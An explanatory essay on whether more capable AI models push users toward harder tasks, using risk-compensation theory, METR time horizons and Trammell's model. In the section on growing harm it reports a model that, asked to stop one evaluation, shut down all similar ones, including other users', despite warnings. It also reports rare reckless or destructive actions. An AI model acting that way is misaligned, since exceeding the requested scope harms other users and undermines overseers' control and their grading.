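# Does rising AI capability push users toward tasks at the edge of reliability?

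## What the claim says and how it could be measured

People use large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code on request, through chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude or as agents that carry out jobs of many steps with little supervision. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model usually fails less often than its predecessor when researchers test both on the same tasks. But users change what they ask for. A lawyer who once used an assistant to tidy up emails may ask its successor to draft a contract, and a programmer who used to request single functions may request a whole feature. Models fail more often at drafting contracts than at tidying emails, so the share of requests that fail falls less than it would if users kept to the same tasks.

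People disagree about how much of the improvement in reliability is lost as users take on harder tasks. Some expect failures in use to stay level, some expect them to fall, and some expect harm to grow even as failures become rarer. The answer determines how far a better test score means fewer failures for the people who rely on the system.

### Two claims

The idea that rising capability pushes users toward harder work contains two claims, which are easy to run together.

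Claim 1: When a model improves, the people who already use it bring it harder tasks.

Claim 2: This shift is large enough to hold the share of tasks that fail roughly constant.

Claim 1 can be true while Claim 2 is false. If users attempt slightly harder tasks and the model improves a lot, their tasks will still fail less often than before. Claim 2 is much stronger because it requires the shift to harder tasks to offset nearly all of the model's improvement. Evidence that people attempt more ambitious work with newer models therefore supports only Claim 1. A constant failure rate establishes neither claim, because several other changes can produce it.

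### Error rates, task mix and offset

The *observed error rate* is the share of users' actual tasks that end in failure. The *fixed-task error rate* is the share of failures on a set of tasks that stays the same from one model to the next, such as a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). The two rates can change differently because the observed rate also depends on the *task mix*, which is how users' tasks are distributed across difficulty and stakes.

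*Task migration* means the same users bringing harder tasks because the system has improved. Where it happens, it carries people toward the *edge of reliability*, the range of difficulty in which a system's chance of success drops from high to low. The *offset* is the share of a fixed-task improvement that a change in use cancels:

offset = 1 − (fall in observed error rate ÷ fall in error rate on the old task mix)

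Suppose tasks come in three levels of difficulty, and a new model fails less often than the old one at every level.

| Difficulty | Old model fails | New model fails | Old task mix | New task mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Medium | 10% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Hard | 40% | 16% | 10% | 30% |

With the old model and the old mix, the observed error rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40, or 7.4%. If users kept the old mix, the new model would lower the rate to 3.1%, a fall of 4.3 percentage points. If they move to the new mix, the new model fails on 6.7% of their tasks, a fall of only 0.7 points. The offset is 1 − 0.7 ÷ 4.3, or about 84%. Users would see little change in their own failure count, even though the new model has at least halved the error rate at every grade of difficulty.

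A smaller shift, to 60% easy, 25% medium and 15% hard tasks, would give an observed error rate of 4.0% and an offset of 21%, so Claim 1 would hold but Claim 2 would not. A larger shift, to 20% easy, 40% medium and 40% hard tasks, would give an error rate of 8.2%, higher than before the upgrade, and an offset of 119%.

Energy economists have long studied the same kind of quantity, which they call rebound. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of replacing an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year with a more efficient one that should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If people respond to the cheaper cooling in ways that use 1 extra kilowatt-hour, the rebound is 10%. Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, express rebound as 1 minus the ratio of actual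 to expected savings, which has the same form as the offset formula. They use the term "backfire" for a rebound that more than cancels the savings, which corresponds to an offset above 100%. Rebound is negative when people save more than the engineering predicts. An offset would be negative if users responded to a better model by bringing it easier tasks, such as chores they had never bothered to delegate.

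Using the old mix as the base is a convention, and the choice affects the measured offset. Demographers faced the same problem when comparing death rates between populations with different age structures. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of their methods, describes how Kitagawa in 1955 split the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the rates at each age and a part due to the age structure, treating the two populations symmetrically. Applied to the example above, a symmetrical split uses the average of the two mixes. The better model then adds 7.1 points and the harder tasks remove 6.4, an offset of 90%. Weighting by the new mix alone gives 93%. The old mix has the advantage of matching what a user would expect from an upgrade before changing any habits, but anyone comparing offsets from two studies should check that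 both used the same base.

None of these figures is weighted by the stakes of the task. A failed limerick and a failed tax return each count as one failure, so an offset computed from counts can be small while the damage from failures grows.

### Changes that resemble migration

The definition of migration specifies the same users because a fast-growing service keeps taking in new people, whose tasks enter the same statistics. In the example, suppose the existing users do move from 70/20/10 to 30/40/30, so that 6.7% of their tasks fail. Meanwhile, newcomers bring twice as many tasks as the existing users, 90% of them easy, 10% medium and none hard, and the new model fails on 1.3% of these. The combined mix is then exactly 70/20/10, the same as before, and the combined error rate is 3.1%. An analyst who saw only the totals would compute an offset of zero and conclude that nobody had changed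 their behaviour, although the existing users have an offset of 84%.

Newcomers can also distort the average in the opposite direction. If the first users came for trivia and later ones come with legal research, average difficulty rises without any individual taking on harder tasks. Following the same people over time distinguishes the two cases. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, sampled about 1,000 conversations per day from Microsoft's Bing Copilot assistant to trace the whole pool, and used the full histories of 11,905 users to trace individuals. The two samples gave different results, and newcomers accounted for most of the change in the pool. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) likewise treats change over time and differences between user groups as separate kinds of shift.

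Users also move tasks between products. A programmer who starts giving difficult debugging to a coding agent instead of a chat product lowers the chat product's observed error rate, and perhaps raises the agent's, while attempting the same work as before. A study of one product therefore cannot settle the question if its users can take hard tasks elsewhere. Comparing products is also difficult because they record work differently. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, estimated success at 67% in its chat product and 49% through its API, the interface that lets businesses build Claude into their own software. The API records in that analysis contain single exchanges, whereas a chat can run over many turns in which the user corrects mistakes, so the same task might count as a success in one and a failure in the other.

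The standard by which people judge success can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines this standard using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. In the paper's model, a visitor rejects both answers when their perceived qualities, *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, both fall below *r*, the lowest quality the visitor will accept. Rejections can become more common because this threshold rises, because people look more closely and notice more flaws, or because they ask harder questions. Only the last of these involves migration. To isolate changes in the judges, Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of unchanged models over time, controlling for the prompts, and found that the verdicts became harsher.

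An error rate based on users' judgments could thus stay level even if answers improve and tasks stay the same. Having one grader apply the same standard to old and new conversations would fix this. Complaints can't replace grading, because many failures draw none. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that in 79% of the failed conversations it identified, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

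Even a clean record of the same people attempting harder tasks would not show what caused the change. Gillingham and colleagues make this point about energy under the heading "No Causality, No Rebound", explaining that demand rises for many reasons and only the part that efficiency causes counts as rebound. They also separate a pure gain in efficiency from one that comes with changes in price or features. AI releases usually combine such changes. A new model may arrive with a lower price or the ability to open spreadsheets, and people may bring it bigger jobs more for those reasons than because it makes fewer mistakes. Users also gain skill with practice, and might have attempted harder work even if the old model had stayed in service.

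### Time horizons and what benchmarks leave out

The best-known measure of how difficult a task AI can handle is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in its collection and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

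The hours in a time horizon measure how long a human expert would need for a task, not how long the agent works, and agents are often several times faster. An agent's reliability also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of around that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

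Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord (2025) explained this decline by proposing that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On this account, the chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that Ord has since given up the constant rate. Zhao also shows that it is impossible to tell from the curve of success against task length alone whether the risk rises or falls during a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve.

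In the constant-rate version, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes fails on about 6.7% of six-minute tasks. If the horizon doubles, failures on six-minute tasks drop to about 3.4%, but a user who has moved on to twelve-minute tasks still sees about 6.7% of them fail. The same holds for any curve of success rate against task length, as long as the improvement multiplies the task length at each success rate by the same factor. A user whose tasks lengthen by that factor sees no change in success. In these terms, Claim 2 is that the tasks people bring lengthen about as fast as the horizon does.

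A benchmark can establish only how fast the horizon grows. METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, whereas users choose their own. Anthropic concludes that better models won't necessarily show higher success rates in usage data, because people may respond by posing harder versions of similar tasks. Users may also avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, in which case the observed error rate will understate how often the model would fail on everything they might have asked.

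Benchmark scores do not supply even the denominator of the offset formula, because test designers seldom weight difficulty as users do. In the worked example, a benchmark with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems would show a drop from 17.3% to 7.0%, which is more than 10 points, compared with 4.3 points for the old task mix. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

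Running users' old requests through a new model gives a better denominator. Potts and Sudhof did this with 2,000 single-turn exchanges from 2023 and 2024. They had four later models answer the original prompts, then graded the old and new answers by the same procedure. They note that the method cannot capture how people's behaviour has changed since. Measuring that change requires present-day conversations, preferably from the same people, graded in the same way.

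Matching old and new tasks by broad category is not enough either. Anthropic points out that "debugging" can mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. If programmers move from small repairs to large ones, debugging's share of the records stays the same, and the extra failures make it look as if the model hasn't improved.

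## Three answers: errors stay level, errors fall, or harm grows

Long before language models existed, researchers argued over whether people offset safety improvements by taking more risk. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes alone would not make driving safer, because a driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin. In 1949 Smeed accepted that there would nearly always be some tendency to do this, but saw no reason for it to cancel every improvement exactly. Leonard Evans (1991) quotes both passages in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* before reviewing the evidence.

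People who expect AI failures to stay level and people who expect them to fall disagree about how often AI will fail. Those who expect harm to grow even as failures become rarer are instead making a claim about how much damage each failure does.

### Errors stay level

The strictest version of this view comes from the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*. Wilde argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on a single factor, the *target level of risk*, which is how much risk people will accept for the benefits they get from it. His entry on the theory in the ILO Encyclopaedia, *Accident Models* (2011), compares the process to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target and adjust. If engineers widen the road, perceived risk falls below the target, so drivers speed up until the two match again. News of the year's accidents then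 affects how dangerous the roads seem, after a delay.

Wilde argued that misjudgments of risk change the accident rate only temporarily, unless people consistently judge the risk too high or too low. Similarly, a slow furnace makes the temperature swing around a thermostat's setting but does not change the average. Otherwise, a lasting reduction in accidents requires people to lower the level of risk they aim for. That level depends on the expected costs and benefits of risky and safe behaviour, so Wilde preferred rewarding people for accident-free records to giving them safer equipment.

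Under Wilde's theory, the number of accidents stays constant per hour of driving or per head of population, but not per kilometre. He illustrates the difference with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one. If the wish to stay healthy is all that limits smoking, smokers will smoke twice as much, and the risk per smoker will stay the same.

The choice of unit matters just as much for AI. Suppose someone gives an assistant 100 tasks a week, and it fails on 6% of them. The user catches half the failures, which leaves three *escaped errors* a week, meaning errors that nobody catches before they take effect. A new model then fails on only 3% of the same tasks. If the user is content with three escaped errors a week, they could get back to that number in several ways.

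| Situation | Tasks per week | Observed error rate | Failures caught | Escaped errors per week | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 6% | Half | 3 | – |
| New model, same habits | 100 | 3% | Half | 1.5 | 0% |
| New model, twice as many tasks | 200 | 3% | Half | 3 | 0% |
| New model, harder tasks | 100 | 6% | Half | 3 | 100% |
| New model, no checking | 100 | 3% | None | 3 | 0% |

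Risk homeostasis predicts that the user will return to three escaped errors a week, but it doesn't predict how. Claim 2 is true only if the user uses the whole gain to take on harder tasks. Wilde could therefore be right about people even if the observed error rate falls by half.

Bill Booth, a parachute equipment engineer, is known for a rule that as skydiving gear becomes safer, skydivers take more chances and so keep the fatality rate constant. His skydiving forum post *Do skydivers care about safety?* (Booth, 2002) describes a case from his own work. Two of his inventions let a jumper open a parachute, discover that it had malfunctioned and cut it away in 500 fewer feet than older gear needed. Many jumpers began opening their parachutes 500 feet lower, which gave them about three more seconds of freefall but no added safety.

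That is an offset of 100% for the jumpers who did it, but Booth wrote of "a lot of jumpers", not all of them, so the average offset was presumably lower. Taken literally, his rule also doesn't fit the sport's history. Brodsky-Chenfeld notes in *Safer Than We Used to Be?* that skydiving's fatality rate has plummeted over 40 years, although he adds that new equipment and disciplines have created new ways to get hurt.

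Many people who use AI at work have less choice about their risks than Booth's skydivers, because someone else decides how much they must get done. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people work with complex technology, describe this situation with the *law of stretched systems*, an idea that goes back to Lawrence Hirschhorn. In *Going Solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) quote his wording that "every system always operates at its capacity" and that people stretch it as soon as there is some improvement. They apply the law to hospitals, where a busy surgical intensive care unit can run out of beds and become the bottleneck. If an AI assistant halves the time a law firm takes to draft a contract, the law implies that the firm will soon expect twice as many contracts, or more complicated ones.

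However, the law describes workload rather than failure. A hospital that fills every new bed is at capacity both before and after it expands, but its staff may make more or fewer mistakes per patient afterward. The law implies a constant error rate only if a system at capacity always fails about equally often.

Jens Rasmussen's 1997 account of accidents in organisations explains how pressure could turn into failures. Rasmussen pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the staff are overloaded, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the boundary of safe operation. Each shortcut makes sense locally and usually causes no accident, so people come to regard it as normal. Safety campaigns push the other way,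 but the pressures to cut costs and save effort remain when the campaigns end.

Woods uses a similar idea, which he calls an envelope. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post comparing the two researchers, suggests that Woods took the term from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds and altitudes in which it can fly properly. The edge of reliability is a blurred boundary of this kind, so a user can move far into the risky range without noticing a sudden change.

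These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If a model got worse, users with a target level of risk would notice more failures and switch to easier tasks or check more carefully. An employee whose manager had set a quota based on the better model could not switch so easily, and failures would rise. If the model stayed the same for a year, users with a fixed target would have no reason to change their habits once they had adjusted to it, but on Rasmussen's account they would keep adding shortcuts. Competitive pressure should also affect a software company with deadlines more than someone asking for recipes.

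Ambition does not necessarily keep the error rate constant. A programmer who wants a whole app instead of a single function will move to harder tasks because they are worth more, and will stop when an even harder task no longer seems worth the risk of failure. The error rate at that point could be higher or lower than before, depending on how much the harder tasks are worth and how quickly the model's failures increase with difficulty.

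### Errors fall

Wilde's critics generally accept that people respond to safer equipment, but they deny that the response must cancel the improvement. In a lecture reviewing the debate, Hedlund describes *risk compensation* as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. People can use up a quarter or three-quarters of an improvement without having a target level of risk to which they must return.

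Evans measured the response with a feedback parameter *f*:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × change expected if nobody altered their behaviour

This is the offset formula with the sign reversed, so an offset of 84% corresponds to an *f* of −0.84, and complete cancellation to −1. Evans sorted 24 comparisons from traffic research and found outcomes ranging from backfire to larger gains because people became more careful. He disliked the name "risk compensation" because it implies a mechanism when researchers have only observed an effect.

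One experiment in his review shows partial compensation. Evans and Herman had drivers wait at a crossing and choose the last moment they would still pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. Full acceleration would have given drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about 74% of the improvement.

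A simple economic model gives the same kind of result. Suppose a driver weighs the time saved by going faster against the expected harm from a crash. Safer roads raise the best speed, but the driver usually keeps part of the safety gain. Evans thought such models offered some insight into partial compensation, though he doubted people drive to save seconds. He mentions a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around in air-conditioned cars to keep cool.

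Wilde's fixed target requires *f* to settle at −1 whenever an improvement leaves the target unchanged, and his critics reject this. In *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data* (1986), Evans concluded that people can cancel a safety benefit completely but that this is "not particularly common". Wilde replied in the same issue of the journal. Part of the dispute is about his choice of unit, since accidents per kilometre can fall while accidents per person do not. Evans argued in a later book that measuring risk by time instead of distance could not remove the very large differences in risk between roads and between decades. He added that drivers know intersections are more dangerous than the road between them but can no more equalise the two than a pilot can make landing as safe as cruising. In a 1990s rebuttal of Wilde, O'Neill and Williams likewise found almost no empirical support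 for the theory and accused him of ignoring studies in which airbags reduced deaths.

Evans also complained that Wilde's supporters reinterpreted the theory whenever evidence went against it. If researchers infer the target from the accident rate, any accident rate will match the target. The same problem would arise with AI if an analyst saw 5% of tasks fail year after year and concluded that users tolerate that rate. To test the theory, the analyst would have to separately measure what users tolerate, for example by asking them or by watching how they respond when failures suddenly become more common.

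In *Do Safety Measures Really Work?*, McKenna lists the assumptions the theory depends on. People must have a simple idea of their accident risk and be able to detect every change in it. They must also be able to compensate completely over time, and it must be impossible to discourage or prevent them from doing so. Any of these assumptions could fail for users of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a month is unlikely to notice that its error rate has fallen from 4% to 2%. A radiologist may have no harder kind of scan to give the software. An employer can forbid staff to use an agent for legal filings.

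Evans's review suggests which safety improvements people are most likely to offset by taking more risk. He expected drivers to respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, and found no measurable response to changes that road users could not notice. He also found little response to devices that reduce the chance of death in a crash without affecting the chance of crashing. If the same holds for AI, users would respond strongly when an assistant stops making obvious mistakes in spreadsheets, but hardly at all when a rare and destructive kind of action becomes ten times rarer. Most of the benefit of making those actions rarer would then remain, unless growing confidence in the assistant's spreadsheets led users to give it more dangerous work.

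Anthropic offers a different reason to expect fewer failures: people may not be using all the capability they already have. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The longest stretches grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out. Anthropic reasoned that if capability alone had set the pace, each release should have produced a jump. It concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

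If Anthropic is right, most tasks lie well inside the edge of reliability, where better models should fail less often. This conflicts with Hirschhorn's claim that systems always operate at capacity, unless "as soon as" can mean months or years. But the overhang also leaves room for users to move toward the edge later. Errors could fall until users catch up, then level off or rise. Anthropic also expects people to extend agents into riskier and more autonomous uses.

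The argument also depends on where one sets the edge of reliability. Anthropic contrasts its figures with METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, while warning that the two are not directly comparable. Few people would choose to work where half of their tasks fail. Someone who needs 99% reliability has to stay far below the 50% horizon, and may look too cautious even though their tasks are already as long as that standard allows. Short tasks are evidence of an overhang only if the user would have accepted more failures in return for longer tasks, or did not know that longer tasks would succeed.

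### Harm grows even if errors fall

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as the best-aligned the company had released, meaning that it most reliably acted as its developers intended. The report adds that the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released. Anthropic was offering it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

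To explain how both statements could be true, Anthropic compares the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger. The argument, with its unstated step made explicit, runs as follows:

Premise 1: The seasoned guide makes fewer careless mistakes than the novice in the same situation.

Premise 2: Clients hire the seasoned guide for more difficult climbs.

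Premise 3: The seasoned guide can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of those climbs.

Premise 4: A mistake in such a place is more likely to kill someone.

Conclusion: The clients of the seasoned guide may be in greater danger overall.

The conclusion includes "may" because the premises do not establish how large each effect is. Anthropic likewise writes that greater scope and capability "can more than cancel out an increase in caution". The climbing analogy also mixes two effects, since a difficult route makes mistakes both more likely and more serious. Anthropic's argument about the model is based on seriousness. The company reports that Claude Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but that these actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models.

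A formula makes the claim easier to examine:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful failure per task × average damage per failure

Suppose a new model causes harmful failures a quarter as often, but each one does ten times as much damage. With the same number of tasks, expected harm is 2.5 times as high. If each failure does only three times as much damage, expected harm falls by a quarter, but if people also double the number of tasks, it rises by half. The chance of failure falls in all three cases, so counting failures is not enough to tell them apart.

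Anthropic gives three reasons why damage might increase. A more capable model can do more when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding. It may also use complex tools in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, which makes casual supervision less effective. And because it can usually work well with more independence and more powerful tools, users have an incentive to supervise it less closely. The first reason concerns the severity of a failure. More powerful tools also let a failure affect more files, accounts and people, and weaker supervision lets more failures go uncaught.

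One incident in the report illustrates reach. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation running on a server. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Because it did stop the requested evaluation, a grader who checked only whether the task was done might have recorded a success. Harm of this kind can grow without appearing in the observed error rate.

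The evidence is limited because all of the most severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic changed its training in response. The incidents also partly reflect Anthropic's own choices, since the company had used the model more widely than its predecessors, with more access and less human involvement. Those choices fit the argument because they are the wider scope in the comparison with the guide, but they also mean that the increase in harm is not inevitable. A company can refuse to give an agent its passwords, for example. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse, and judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be very low, though higher than before.

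Pointers Gone Wild's *The AI Safety Paradox*, a programmer's essay from 2026, makes a similar argument from a user's point of view. The author finds that newer models understand a codebase from a sentence or two of instructions and make far fewer mistakes, and thinks they are probably safer. But a failure can cause more damage, because the agents can do more and because people connect them to more tools and services as they come to trust them. The essay notes that Claude Code has a command to run it in a sandbox, which limits what it can access, but that the sandbox is off by default.

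The essay's author also thinks that people stop fearing whatever they live with for long enough, much as parents stop watching a child who has grown into a teenager. If so, users would give an agent more access over time even if it had not improved. This differs from the comparison with the seasoned guide, whom clients hire for demonstrated skill. The author offers the idea as an observation about human nature, without measuring it.

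### Where the views part

The views differ first over whether existing users will bring harder tasks to a better model. Competitive pressure and ambition both suggest that they will, and doing so is one of several responses possible under Wilde's theory. An overhang implies that they may be slow to do it. If people keep giving a better model the same tasks, the observed error rate will fall, although they could still cancel the benefit by doing more of those tasks or checking less.

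Wilde and Evans agree that people respond to safety improvements but disagree about how much. There may be no single offset for AI, because pressure, habit and the supply of harder tasks all vary. A company that has run out of difficult work for its coding agent could have a low offset while its competitor has a high one.

The outcome also depends on how well people can judge which tasks a model does reliably. Wilde concedes that his mechanism fails to hold actual risk at the target if people consistently misjudge the risk. Users who underestimate a model will stay on easy tasks and see few failures. Users who overestimate it may take on so much that their error rate rises, giving an offset above 100%. Experience corrects these mistakes only if failures are common enough to learn from and obvious enough to notice. In the forum thread that Booth started, another skydiver, bill von, replied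 that most jumpers who buy less safe gear are not knowingly trading safety for fashion. They rarely see equipment fail, he wrote, so it is hard to convince them that it could. Users of an AI model that fails once in a thousand tasks could discount the chance of failure for the same reason.

Another disagreement is about whether users check less as models improve. People may examine a machine's work less carefully because it is usually right, which researchers call *automation complacency*. If checking weakens enough, more errors can go unnoticed even though the model makes fewer of them. According to Anthropic's system card, users are tempted to supervise capable models less closely. The company's study of autonomy gives more reason for optimism. It found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often, and suggested that they were supervising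 differently rather than abandoning supervision. Users can interrupt to catch a mistake while the agent is working, but not if the mistake looks correct or the action takes effect before they can respond.

Finally, the views differ on whether frequency is the right measure. Claim 2 is about failures per task, Wilde's theory is about accidents per person or per hour, and the comparison with the mountaineering guide is about total danger. All three can be right about the same users. Their tasks might fail less often, but each person might bring so many more tasks that they see as many failures as before, and the worst failures might do more damage. The failure rate may be a good enough guide for someone who wants help with emails, but a company that lets an agent change its customer database also has to consider how many records one mistake could destroy and whether it could restore them.

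## When would a sensible user keep the error rate constant?

In Wilde's theory, people keep their accident rate steady because they have a target for it. People without a target could also arrive at a constant rate by weighing the gains from more ambitious use against the losses when it goes wrong. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, used a small model to work out when this happens. He wrote about an AI developer that risks an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, but points out that the formula isn't specific to catastrophes. It applies to anyone who deploys something that may fail.

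### Trammell's model

Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. If the system causes a catastrophe, the developer gets 0. If it doesn't, the developer gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without AI, compared with the catastrophe. A positive *k* means that the developer would rather have no AI than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), which is 100% when *C* is zero, falls as capability rises and rises with safety work. So:

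expected payoff = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

One more small unit of capability raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer gains by going further until the two are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. The best choice is therefore *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *S* is smaller than *k*. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives:

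chance of survival = exp(−1 + *k*/*S*)

If *k* is zero, the chance of survival is 1/e, or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. Doubling *S* leads the developer to double *C*, and the two changes cancel.

If *k* is positive and *S* is larger than *k*, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With *k* = 1, for example:

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Expected payoff |
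|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 |

The developer isn't making a mistake, since the expected payoff rises in every row. With little safety work, deploying anything isn't worth the risk, so the developer deploys nothing and nobody is in danger. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile. Trammell compares safety work to a subsidy for growing carrots, which makes carrots cheaper for someone who also buys potatoes. Carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. Safety work shouldn't be expected to raise the chance of survival much, just as a carrot subsidy wouldn't do much to make people eat more potatoes.

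Some changes to the model alter the survival rate without making it depend on safety work. Suppose *k* is zero and the developer believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have. It then chooses twice as much capability, and survival drops to about 14% and stays there as *S* grows. If the chance of survival is instead 1 − *C*²/*S*, the developer chooses the capability that makes survival two-thirds, whatever the value of *S*.

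The result no longer holds if useful capability has a ceiling. If the developer in the table can't benefit from going beyond *C* = 9, raising *S* from 10 to 20 lifts survival from 41% to 64%, and raising it to 100 lifts survival to 91%. Trammell thinks some ceiling is realistic, so he expects safety work often to lower the chance of survival at first and raise it later. He suggests that aeroplanes fit this pattern. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes, but once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer.

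### Whether anyone is holding back

A reader commented that the strong result requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people are achieving much less than they would if safety were no concern. The reader doubted that this was true of AI developers and thought it might never be. A developer that is already going as fast as it can cannot respond to a safety improvement by speeding up, so the improvement reduces risk by its full amount.

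The reader thought a future with restrained developers was realistic. In that future, the developer least worried about the risks is the most likely to press ahead, so closer agreement about the risks would help. The reader argued that much technical safety work already helps developers agree by showing how large the risks are.

Trammell mostly accepted the objection. He had already conjectured that safety concerns weren't limiting capability much in 2024, and that this might change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. He added a line to his introduction saying it wasn't obvious whether compensation mattered much for AI. He also expects compensation to be only partial in most fields, because of ceilings and because people take time to respond.

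For ordinary users, restraint means withholding tasks from a model because it might fail at them. The deployment overhang that Anthropic described, in which people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle, would count as restraint if people do this because they fear the agents will fail. It wouldn't count if people have no harder tasks to delegate, or haven't thought of delegating the ones they have.

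### Choosing the length of a task

The same reasoning applies to someone deciding how long a task to give an AI agent. The calculations that follow are an illustration with invented payoffs, which neither Trammell nor Ord made. They use the half-life model from *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, in which Ord treats a long task as a chain of steps where one failed step ruins the whole. For a task of length *d*, in human working time, and an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*:

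chance of success = 2^(−*d*/*h*)

Suppose a successful task of length *d* is worth *d*^*a* and a failed one is worth nothing. The exponent *a* describes how fast value grows with length. If *a* is 1, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, and if *a* is 0.1, it is worth 7% more. Making a task 1% longer raises its value by about *a*% and lowers the chance of success by about (*d*/*h*) × ln 2 percent. The two effects balance when *d* = *a* × *h*/ln 2, where the chance of success is e^(−*a*).

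The user's success rate does not depend on the horizon. A user with *a* = 1 chooses tasks about 1.44 times as long as the horizon and succeeds 37% of the time, as in Trammell's model with *k* = 0. A user with *a* = 0.1 chooses tasks about one-seventh as long as the horizon and succeeds 90% of the time. When a better model doubles the horizon, both choose tasks twice as long and fail as often as before.

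Failure carries no penalty in this example, so a success rate of 37% is less reckless than it may sound. Some people do delegate tasks when the odds of success are fairly low. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own.

Failure usually costs something, such as the time needed to undo the damage. Suppose success earns *d* and failure costs *c* × *d*. The best chance of success, *p*, then solves:

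*p* × (1 + ln *p*) = *c*/(1 + *c*)

If the loss from a failure equals the gain from a success (*c* = 1), the user chooses tasks that succeed about 73% of the time. If the loss is nine times the gain (*c* = 9), the figure is about 95%. With a one-hour horizon, the first user delegates 27-minute tasks and the second delegates tasks of four and a half minutes. Doubling the horizon to two hours doubles these lengths to 54 and nine minutes but leaves the success rates unchanged.

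If the horizon doubles and the user doubles the length of the task, the chance of success stays the same, while the gain from success and the loss from failure both double. This scales every option equally, so their ranking doesn't change, and the user's best choice is a task twice as long with the same error rate.

This scaling works for any success curve that keeps its shape as the horizon grows. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord prefers a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, for how the risk changes during a task. When failure is free, a user facing such a curve chooses a success rate of e^(−*a*/κ). Ord puts κ at about 0.6 for AI agents, which would lower the two success rates above from 37% to 19% and from 90% to 85%, but neither would depend on the horizon.

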